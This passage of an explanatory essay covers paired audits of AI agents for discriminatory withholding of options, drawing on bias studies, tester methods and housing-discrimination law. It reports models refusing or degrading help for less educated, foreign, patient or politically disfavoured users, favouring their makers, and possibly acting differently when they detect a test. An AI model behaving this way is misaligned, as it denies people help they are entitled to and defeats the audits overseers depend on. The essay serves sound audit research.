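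Li and colleagues also compared two sets of biographies for black users and two for white users, much like an identical-persona control. Between sets for the same race, refusals of political requests did not differ significantly, but refusals of requests for prohibited information, such as how to cheat in a test, did. The study also found that women, younger people and Asian Americans were refused prohibited information more often, but these findings are less reliable because they may reflect the particular biographies. ChatGPT wrote the biographies and gave every Asian-American user a family country of origin, which it often left out for black and white users.

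### Education and country of origin

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured wrong answers and refusals. They put 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography, to GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the 2024 version of Claude Opus. Each question had one correct answer, so they could tell when a model gave it to one user but not to another.

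All three models were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography of the user. The other two models refused these users no more often than they refused anyone else. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also avoided subjects including nuclear power and women's health with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

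Nationality alone mattered much less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences, while Claude did worse for Iranians. The biographies were often caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. But people can reveal the same traits without a biography. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing changed models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, though it did not measure whether models left out options.

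### Code for politically disfavoured groups

The American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote worse code for groups that the Chinese government disfavours (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and used the system prompt to say whom the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 responses.

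DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt named no client, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. These rates measure code quality rather than the options offered, but the difference matters to users who can't check the code, because they get a working program and no sign that the model writes safer code for other people.

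The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description had 250 responses, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons. Lawfare suspected the company of picking the most striking results. CrowdStrike does report significantly less secure code for several descriptions that mention Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and this repeated pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone.

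The refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. It refused requests for the Islamic State 61% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries*. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning, and found that the model sometimes planned the program in detail and then refused in one line.

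None of this shows that DeepSeek meant to sabotage anyone's code. CrowdStrike thinks it more likely that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line also gave these names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work.

### The same case from a patient and a doctor

The closest thing to a count of missing options by affiliation comes from medicine. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026), a physician, wrote 22 pairs of cases, each presented once by a patient and once by a doctor, and listed six to eight things that a good answer to each case should include, which serves as the benchmark list.

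In one case, a patient whose psychiatrist had retired had ten days of a sedative left and asked how to reduce the dose safely. Stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. In five runs, Claude Opus never gave the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one every time a psychiatrist asked about the same situation.

In the pairs Gringras checked in detail, patients got 13.1 percentage points fewer of the items a cautious model might consider risky to share. The other items showed no significant difference, so the models were not simply giving patients shorter answers.

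Some of that gap could be legitimate. A psychiatrist can monitor the patient and prescribe more, and Gringras warns in the model answer that ten days is too short for a full reduction. Claude also warned the patient about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. The pairs also differed in wording and in whether a clinician was present. Every pair differed in at least one clinical detail, and 14 of the 22 had different model answers. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole framing, not the profession alone.

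The measured gap also depended on which model was the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 did the detailed scoring, although Claude Opus was one of the models under test. On a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omissions, its scores gave an average gap of 0.38 between patients and doctors, while Gemini 3 Flash's gave 0.22. Gemini's scores gave a gap of only 0.06 for Claude Opus, so the sedative case may not be typical of that model.

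GPT-5.2 returned blank answers to a third of the questions from doctors and to none of those from patients. Nearly all of the blanks came from runs that had hit the limit on output length. An auditor who counted them as refusals would have wrongly reported the reverse bias, with the model withholding answers from doctors.

### When the agent acts as the user

An agent that acts for someone may choose for them without ever offering a list of options. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the model's choices differed depending on the group it was playing. For example, when playing very conservative people, it tended to choose paper over digital options, such as filling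 in the census offline.

An agent that treats its user this way might send off the paper form without mentioning the website. But the experiment measured the choices of simulated people, not what an agent offers a real person. The researchers also searched for situations that produced a difference and rewrote many that did not, so the 506 situations can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

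### Rivals, regulators and reporters

No published test appears to have checked whether an AI agent withholds options from people who work for its operator's rivals, a regulator or the press. CrowdStrike came close with client descriptions that included large American technology companies, a government organisation and a human rights group, but it did not publish separate results for them.

There is some evidence that models favour their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favourably each company's models discussed stories about that company, after adjusting for how bad each story was and how positive each model was overall. A score of 1 would mean the models were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to the other companies.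 xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism.

These effects are modest, and the newest model tested from each of the four companies was the least partial to its maker. Finke and Casper did not set out to vary who was asking. But if a model plays down its maker's problems for an ordinary user, it is reasonable to ask whether it does so more for a reporter.

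An auditor could have two personas ask an agent for published complaints about its operator, or for alternatives to the operator's product, and compare the answers with a benchmark list. A reporter may get a fuller answer than an accountant simply because reporters need more detail, so the auditor should pair a reporter who covers the AI industry with one who covers another subject, such as farming. The auditor should also check for gaps in both directions. An agent might leave out options for a rival's employee, or it might give a regulator a more complete list than ordinary users get.

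## Whether testers are treated like real users

A paired audit assumes that an agent treats testers as it would treat real users with the same traits. That assumption was fairly safe for housing testers, who walked into the same offices as everyone else, but it is less safe for AI agents. In most of the AI audits described so far, a program sent requests to a model that had no record of any earlier conversation, which is not how people look for a flight or an apartment.

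If an artificial setting makes the answers worse by the same amount for both personas, the measured gap between them is still accurate. The measurement is wrong when the setting changes the gap, for example because the audit leaves out the old chats from which an agent would have guessed a user's income.

### Websites and developer access

Most people use a chatbot through its website or app. Researchers usually use its *API*, a connection that lets a developer's program send requests to the model. The API is quick and cheap, and it lets researchers choose the exact model. But the company may give the website's version its own instructions, search tools and filters.

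Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared the shopping advice that chatbots give through their websites and through their APIs. In September 2026 they took 117 short shopping questions written by real chatbot users and asked the ChatGPT and Gemini websites each one three times without logging in. Less than a third of a second after each answer arrived, they sent the same question through the API. The table shows the average overlap in the sites that the answers cited, measured by the Jaccard index.

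| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Website, asked twice | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, asked twice | 37.9% | 43.0% |

Answers from the website and the API overlapped about half as much as two answers from the same website, so chance explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. The real difference between the website and the API may be somewhat larger, because the researchers waited about two hours between repeats but almost no time between querying the website and the API.

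ChatGPT's API also cited more manufacturers, while its website cited more technology reviewers. An agent that reads different pages may well find different products, but the comparison covered only the sources cited, not the products recommended.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from using the website rather than the API. ChatGPT's website didn't show which model it was running. When the researchers asked, it answered GPT-5.6 Luna, so they used that model in the API, but a chatbot's answer about its own identity is weak evidence. Either way, an audit of the API would not have shown what visitors to the website were getting.

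The API does have one advantage for an audit of missing options. For each answer, ChatGPT's API listed the pages its search had returned, about 37 of them, as well as the three or so that the answer cited. An auditor could use such a list to check whether the search missed an option or the model left out one that the search had found.

Chatbot websites also give less consistent answers than APIs. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same test questions through the API and on the website, with memory and chat history switched off. On average, the models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API, and their repeated answers agreed slightly more often. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse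 on the website.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's but barely changed the gap in accuracy. Neither this study nor the shopping one varied who the user was, so it is still unknown whether testing through the API makes the gap between two personas look larger or smaller.

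Testing a website is slow. To stay within the companies' limits and avoid setting off bot detection, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 requests every three hours. At that pace, the 2,960 pairs needed to detect a 3-point difference in the earlier worked example would take about five days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies make many updates without announcing them, so the product could change during the test. That is another reason for both testers in a pair to ask at the same moment.

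### Accounts with a past

Testers are easier to match if they log out or switch off memory, but this removes much of what an agent would know about a real user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured the difference this makes. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. They also sent the prompts through the API, with no history attached, to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models the participants were using.

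On all nine questions, the real users got more varied recommendations than the API gave. When the prompt asked for companies, 93% of the API's answers named Tesla, compared with 35% of the answers that users got. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. An auditor with blank accounts would have concluded that nearly everyone hears about Tesla, when about two-thirds of these users did not.

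Personalisation may not explain all of that variety. The users' answers came from the website and the comparison answers came from the API, and the two can differ even with memory off. A second group of users, with memory off, would have helped to separate the two causes. Both models are also old, and newer assistants may use a person's history differently.

To imitate a real user through the API, the researchers put one of three things before the question: a randomly chosen old chat, an old chat on a related subject, or a short description of the user. The short descriptions came closest to the variety among real users but often overshot it. A set of invented profiles could match the amount of variety and still produce the wrong recommendations.

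The overshoot may occur because a short profile gives the model little other information. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, two emails likewise often produced a larger gap between rich and poor users than all ten did. Testing with a blank account may therefore miss a gap that real users face, and testing with a profile that has one striking detail may exaggerate it.

Auditors can also build up an account's history before the test begins. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) had accounts search for a topic and watch 25 matching videos, then waited a day before recording what TikTok recommended. Some accounts watched only videos about US politics, and politics then filled most of their feeds. Others also watched 25 cooking videos, and TikTok then showed them far more cooking than politics.

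The history an auditor invents for a persona can therefore determine the result. Both personas in a pair need the same history, and the audit is worth repeating with a different one to see whether the gap remains. Pecher and colleagues also warn that a platform may treat new accounts differently, and an account is still new after a day of watching videos.

### Testers run by programs

A *sock puppet* is an artificial account or scripted user that a researcher creates to test an online system. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using sock puppets the way housing audits use testers. Their paper begins with an early case of steering by computer, involving SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Travel agents tended to pick the first flight listed, and American often listed its own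 flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage.

US regulators responded in 1984 by requiring reservation systems to disclose how they ranked flights. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern systems, because even an expert who reads the code often can't tell what it will do with a particular person's data without running it on that data and recording the results.

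In a sock-puppet audit, the researcher creates a set of accounts and assigns each one a trait at random. A program makes all of them perform the same actions and saves what each is shown. Some accounts have identical traits so that the researcher can measure noise, as in Hannak and colleagues' study of shopping sites. The method gives the researcher far more control than a survey of real users, and it works for traits that people are reluctant to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. But Sandvig and colleagues preferred to pay real people to run assigned searches, mainly because they expected legal trouble over fake accounts.

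A fixed script is enough for a search engine, but chatbots ask questions back. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' audit, 82% of ChatGPT's product recommendations and 94% of Gemini's came with a question for the user. A script can't answer a question its writer didn't foresee, so some auditors now have a language model play the user.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, audited personalization on the social network X in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, using census figures and survey data on Americans' political views, and created 80 accounts for each. GPT-4o read every post shown to an account and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

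Twenty of the 80 accounts showed X the persona's own details. The others each changed one detail: 20 had a different age, 20 had a name that suggested a different gender, and 20 connected to the internet from a different place. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same throughout. If the persona was a young woman, GPT-4o kept acting as a young woman even on accounts whose birth date made her 60.

The researchers thus compare each persona with itself across the four groups. GPT-4o may be bad at playing a conservative, but it is equally bad in every group, so the fault should cancel out when the researchers subtract one group's results from another's. However, if X responds to a user's age only when the account behaves like a real person's, poor acting would hide the effect in every group.

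The design also revealed differences that an average would have missed. Across all personas, 2 of 18 effects of age, gender and location were significant at the 5% level, and neither survived correction for multiple comparisons. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at that level, about twice as many as expected by chance. Changing the same detail seems to have shifted some personas' feeds one way and others' the opposite way. The results for individual personas, which Morosini and colleagues treat as exploratory, come from new accounts in the weeks around a presidential election.

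The most useful part of this design for auditing an AI agent is where it puts the cue. If the auditor tells the model simulating the testers that one is black and the other white, the model may write different messages for each, and the agent would then be answering different requests. It is safer to give the model the same instructions for both testers and put the cue where only the agent receives it, such as in the account name.

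### How well a model plays a user

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested simulated customers on tasks such as returning an order to an online shop, with GPT-4o as the shop's agent. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That difference of about 9 points is as large as many of the gaps auditors look for, so results from audits that use different models to simulate users aren't directly comparable.

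They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do some of the tasks. Among Americans, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results with simulated customers were also less accurate in predicting the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success with real and simulated customers at each level. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

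Some of that error arises because the researchers set the difficulty levels by the simulated customers' own success rates. The simulation had always failed the hardest tasks, so real people could only do as well or better on them. This applies to both groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. The researchers compared both groups with the same simulated customers, so the results show the danger of using one standard tester to represent everybody. They don't show how well a model would do if told to write in the dialect.

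Individual shoppers seem harder to imitate than average behavior. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, and then had a model repeat each person's tasks from a description of that person. The model was good at matching whether the person bought anything, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product, though a person who shopped twice might not choose the same one either. The model's steps also soon diverged from the person's, which is more worrying for an audit because an agent's later answers depend on what the user does.

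A simulated user's persona can change during the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that plays a 30-year-old man and talks to one of two AI health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or a less active man if the coach speaks in general terms. Any difference in the two men's satisfaction could then come from the men rather than the coaches.

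To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about things that no conversation should change, such as race or citizenship. They compare the answers under the two conditions with a measure called *total variation distance*:

distance = ½ × Σ |share giving an answer in condition 1 − share giving it in condition 2|

Suppose 30% of simulated users give their race as white after talking to one coach and 50% do after talking to the other, and everyone else in both groups gives the same other answer. The total variation distance between the two groups is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. To allow for chance, the auditor also needs the distance between two runs of the same condition.

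Lin and colleagues found such shifts both in simulated surveys and in conversations with book and film recommenders, although two smaller models showed little change in the film test. Adding more traits to the persona often reduced the problem, especially when the traits were relevant to the task, but general traits such as region and education sometimes made it worse.

In a paired audit, these shifts could magnify a small difference. Suppose an agent happens to show one tester a luxury hotel first. The model playing that tester may begin to act rich and ask about a spa, so the agent's next list will be even more expensive. To prevent this, the auditor can give both testers the same sheet of facts, including a budget, to use when answering the agent's questions. It also makes sense to compare the agent's first replies separately, before the testers start behaving differently.

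### Recognising a test

A model may change its behaviour if it infers that a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions to find out whether the models could tell them apart. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Those models are no longer current, so today's are probably better still.

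This measures what models can do when asked, and doesn't show that they consider the question while searching for a flight. *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control simulated robots, found visible reasoning that suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single reply and 6% of longer ones. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Visible reasoning may miss some cases, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

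*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But a blatantly dangerous task could cause both suspicion and caution, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

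None of this research measured whether an agent offers more options to someone it takes for a tester. If it does, both testers would get unusually full lists, and the audit would find less withholding than real users experience. The audit could also overstate withholding if one persona looks more artificial than the other, perhaps because its biography is a caricature. An auditor can check for this by having a separate model rate how test-like each persona appears in the finished transcripts, then comparing the ratings.

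Operators have more evidence of an audit than their models do, because they can see dozens of new accounts asking the same question from the same network at regular intervals. Blocking those accounts would alert the auditor, but an operator could quietly give them better answers and pass the audit without changing how it treats its customers. Morosini and colleagues tried to avoid detection on X by creating accounts gradually, pausing between actions and connecting from places that matched the personas. TikTok didn't ban any of Pecher and colleagues' accounts, but it may still have noticed them.

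Realistic requests make testers harder to recognise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took shopping questions from real chats and kept the original spelling. The median length was eight words. Many audit prompts are much longer and open with a tidy biography of the user. A short request, such as "cheapest nonstop chicago to denver friday morning", can still be precise enough to check.

Accounts that are months old, with ordinary use spread over that time, help because they don't stand out as a batch of new sign-ups and they give the agent a normal amount of history to work from. Recruited users are better still, because the person, the account and the history are all real.

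An auditor who recruits real users can't randomly assign their race or income. If black and white users get different lists from their own accounts, the cause might be race, where they live, or what they have asked before. Recruited users are more useful for testing cues that anyone can add to a request. For instance, an auditor could ask a random half of them to mention that they have compared prices elsewhere, and see whether the agent offers that half more options.

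### Choosing the testers

The four kinds of tester have different strengths:

| Tester | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained person playing a persona | High in conversation, lower if the account is new | Moderate, because people vary | Highest per test |
| Recruited user on their own account | Highest | Lowest | High |
| Sock puppet on the website | Moderate, with a real product but an invented history | High | Moderate |
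| Program using the API | Lowest | Highest | Lowest |

Recruited users cost more than their wages suggest because each can get through only a few prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid participants $12 an hour and limited each to 13 prompts because people in their pilot tests dropped out of longer surveys. A program can send 13 requests through an API in seconds.

An auditor who can't afford to recruit thousands of real users can combine the methods. The API is cheap enough to try hundreds of requests and find those where two personas seem to get different lists. Sock puppets can then repeat only those requests on the website, using new runs to filter out chance findings. A smaller group of recruited users can also send a few of them with a randomly assigned cue.

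If the gap appears through the API but not on the website, the product's own instructions or filters may be removing it, or the website may be running a different model. If it appears for sock puppets but not for recruited users with the same cue, the users' real histories may be outweighing the cue, or there may be too few users to detect the gap. The most suspicious result is a gap that appears for recruited users but never for sock puppets. The users' histories could explain it, but so could an operator that recognises test accounts. Repeating the test with volunteers' old accounts, first with memory on and then with it off, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

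## Who may run these audits and what a finding can be used for

Every housing tester deceives someone, at least by pretending to want the apartment. US housing law has allowed this since *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a tester could sue over a false answer even if she expected it and never meant to rent.

### Who can sue

In 1978, a fair housing group in Richmond, Virginia, sent testers to ask Havens Realty about apartments in a nearby suburb. According to their complaint, Havens told Sylvia Coleman, a black tester, four times that nothing was available, but told white testers, including Kent Willis, that there were vacancies.

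The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as giving everyone a right to truthful information about housing, so the false answer was itself the injury, and it didn't matter why Coleman had asked. The Act's ban on refusing to rent or sell protects only people who have made a "bona fide offer", but Congress left that condition out of the ban on false answers.

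Willis could not sue as a tester, because Havens had told him the truth. The Court let both testers try to show that steering had harmed them as local residents, and it let the group sue over the strain on its counselling service. Coleman had established a tester's right to sue but could not use it, because she had missed the 180-day deadline for that claim. Congress later extended the deadline to two years.

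An AI agent that falsely tells a black user there are no apartments would fit the ruling closely, at least if a landlord or broker runs it. Whether the Act covers a general chatbot is less clear. An agent that leaves apartments out without saying so is a harder case, but HUD's regulations treat limiting information about suitable homes as a form of the same violation. The tester who got the shorter list would have to be the plaintiff, and she would need a benchmark list to show what was missing. If the tester was a script, a court would also have to decide whether the agent had misinformed the person who ran it.

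The ruling rests on the wording of one statute, so it doesn't automatically protect testers under other laws. In 2000, a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that two testers who had applied for a receptionist's job could sue under the main employment discrimination law, but not under an older law on the right to make contracts, because they had not wanted the job.

Another case more closely resembled the withholding of options. Deborah Laufer, who has a disability, sued hundreds of hotels whose websites did not say whether their rooms were accessible, although she had no plans to stay in them. Lower courts disagreed about whether she could sue, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2023 without settling the question. In 2024 the Court called *Havens* an unusual case and said that an organisation can't sue merely because it has spent money opposing a defendant's conduct.

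A tester who asks an AI agent for flights probably has no legal right to a truthful answer. If the two personas differ only in wealth, most US discrimination law doesn't apply. The auditor can still publish the result or take it to a regulator, which doesn't have to show that it was harmed itself.

### From a newspaper's tests to penalties

Newsday's *Long Island Divided* (2019) shows how much a published audit can lead to. The newspaper found that the authorities had done no significant testing of Long Island's estate agents for almost a decade, so it hired 25 testers, fitted them with hidden cameras and ran 86 paired tests.

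| Minority tester | Tests | Unequal treatment | Average listings for minority tester | Average listings for white tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39 | 49% | 26 | 39 |
| Hispanic | 31 | 39% | 42 | 42 |
| Asian | 16 | 19% | 18 | 22 |

Hispanic testers got as many listings as their white partners, but Newsday looked at more than the number of homes and found unequal treatment in 39% of the tests with Hispanic testers. In 24% of all tests, agents sent the two testers to noticeably different areas. In 8%, agents set stricter conditions for the minority tester, such as refusing to show houses without proof of mortgage approval.

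Newsday counted a case only if two fair housing experts independently saw evidence of a violation. The overall rate was 40%, but this is closer to a gross difference than a net one because Newsday did not subtract differences that could arise by chance. The rate for Asian testers is based on 3 cases in 16 tests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%. Newsday tested each agent only once and acknowledged that no single result proved that an agent had broken the law.

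One agent told a black tester that the people in Brentwood, a mostly Hispanic and black community, were "the nicest people", but emailed the white tester to suggest looking up gang violence there. She later said she had warned the white tester after hearing a news report on the day of their house tours. Newsday noted that the gang killings had already had wide coverage, but one pair of visits isn't enough to rule out her explanation.

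The state attorney general's office ran its own undercover tests of three companies rather than simply adopting the newspaper's findings. According to WSHU (2022), a public radio station, the office found through these tests that the companies' agents steered buyers of colour away from white neighbourhoods. The companies paid $115,000 to settle, and The Real Deal (2022), a property news outlet, reports that none of them admitted wrongdoing.

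Newsday reported that the state's licensing department opened 80 investigations and revoked an agent's licence over alleged housing bias, apparently for the first time in more than 20 years. Newsday found that the department eventually penalised 15 of the 36 agents the newspaper had named, revoking three licences, suspending seven and fining five agents between $500 and the legal maximum of $2,000.

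The legislature also passed nine laws, which the governor signed in December 2021, that raised fines, required more training and increased brokers' fees to pay for undercover testing, according to Newsday. The 2024–25 budget added $2 million for testing, bringing the fund to nearly $5 million (Newsday's *New York budget deal boosts funding for housing discrimination testing*). This state funding for further testing may be the audit's most lasting result.

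### Terms of service and the law on hacking

Newsday's testers could walk into an office without agreeing to anything, but someone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract that often forbids what an auditor wants to do. OpenAI's terms have required accurate information at registration and banned automatic extraction of the chatbot's output. Anthropic's consumer terms have banned access by bots and scripts except through its API. Using the API is the easy way to comply, but its answers can differ from the website's.

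Breaking these terms once looked like it might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed sock-puppet audits in 2014, challenged the law in court with other researchers. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, had worked on Hannak and colleagues' study of shopping and travel sites and now wanted to create false profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination.

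In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that violating a public website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He dismissed the researchers' challenge to the Act because it did not criminalize their planned work. Other courts don't have to follow his ruling. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of someone's access.

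Neither ruling stops a company from suing an auditor for breach of contract or closing the auditor's accounts. A company can close accounts quickly and without going to court. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had collected through a browser extension.

In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow set rules. The companies would also promise not to suspend these testers' accounts without an independent way to appeal. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some academic research on model safety, though its scope was unclear. An auditor who plans to open 200 accounts under invented names would be wise to get written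 permission, but asking for it would alert the operator to the audit.

### What European authorities and researchers can do

Public authorities in the European Union don't need that permission. Since January 2020, Regulation 2017/2394 has required member states to give their consumer authorities the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary. An authority could therefore pose as two different shoppers and keep the purchases as evidence.

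The power covers only suspected cross-border breaches of listed consumer laws, and only authorities can use it, not academics or newspapers. It suits an audit of hidden commissions better than one of racial bias, because EU consumer law specifically bans search results that conceal paid placement.

The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks, which include discrimination. The procedure for requesting non-public data began in October 2025. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

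These rules cover an AI agent only if it is part of a designated service, and the Act doesn't give anyone a right to open false accounts. But internal data could provide information that a paired audit lacks, such as the options a search found and the agent then dropped.

### US policy in 2026

An auditor in the United States also needs an authority willing to act on the evidence, and the federal government has been withdrawing from part of this work. On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its regulations on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody meant it to.

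HUD has proposed removing the regulation that spells out what each side has to prove in a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. It argues that courts should settle the question themselves because they no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. People could still bring these claims, because the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015 and HUD can't undo that ruling.

The proposal does not affect *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. An audit in which only the stated race differs provides evidence of disparate treatment. Disparate impact matters more when an agent responds to something correlated with race. For example, a model that gives worse answers to people who write in African American Vernacular English may never have guessed anyone's race. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, OLMo never guessed race from dialect.

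Other agencies have gone further. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact to enforce the main fair-lending law (National Law Review, *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination*, 2026). Consumer advocates have challenged that rule in court (Perera, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, 2026). The Small Business Administration dropped its own disparate-impact provisions in September but kept the option of using unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination (National Law Review, *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*, 2026). A plaintiff could still use a paired audit in that way.

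Some states have resisted. In September, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

Funding for testing is also in doubt. HUD usually awards more than 100 grants a year, of $75,000 to $425,000 each, to groups that prevent and investigate housing discrimination. In July it announced it would instead spend $46 million of the available $56 million on five grants, with $25 million going to one law school. HUD said it was modernising the programme and broadening participation. A federal judge in Boston blocked the plan on 26 August because HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for it (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing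 groups*).

A letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Al Green's office (2026), says that HUD has suggested it will appeal the ruling and that its notice for 2026 funding excludes any group that received a grant from the 2023 or 2024 funds. The Chicago Crusader's *Despite key courtroom fair housing victories, HUD seeks more cuts* reports that HUD also wants to cut the part of the programme that pays for testing.

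Fair housing groups have already lost staff. *Trump's War on Fair Housing* (Covert, 2026) reports that the Southwest Fair Housing Council in Arizona laid off four of its eight employees when its grant ran out in 2025. The council won new grants in April 2026 and hired three people. Nationally, private groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from the year before. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) argues that the fall doesn't mean less discrimination. The alliance has a stake in this argument because it is suing HUD over the grants, but groups with fewer staff would plausibly handle fewer complaints even if landlords discriminated just as much.

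Audits of AI agents depend less on these grants, because a program can replace most of the testers. But people still have to find the users an agent has harmed and take their cases to court.

### Deceiving a person and deceiving a model

A housing tester takes up an agent's time under false pretences, and the agent may lose a job over what the tester reports. Newsday's testers secretly recorded 240 hours of meetings. In most of the tests, its experts did not agree that there was evidence of unequal treatment, but the agents had still given up an afternoon to someone who did not intend to buy a house.

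The usual defence of hiding the test from agents is that they serve the public and already owe every customer equal treatment, so the test places no extra duty on them. An agent who knew which customer was the tester would also treat that customer well, and nobody would learn how the agent treats the others. This defence is good when the lie is small and the matter is serious, but weaker when the auditor publishes a person's name after one meeting.

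Lying to a model doesn't waste anyone's time, so most of the objection to using false personas doesn't apply. The operator pays for some computing and may dislike the result, but a company that sells a service to millions of people has a weak claim to choose who may check it.

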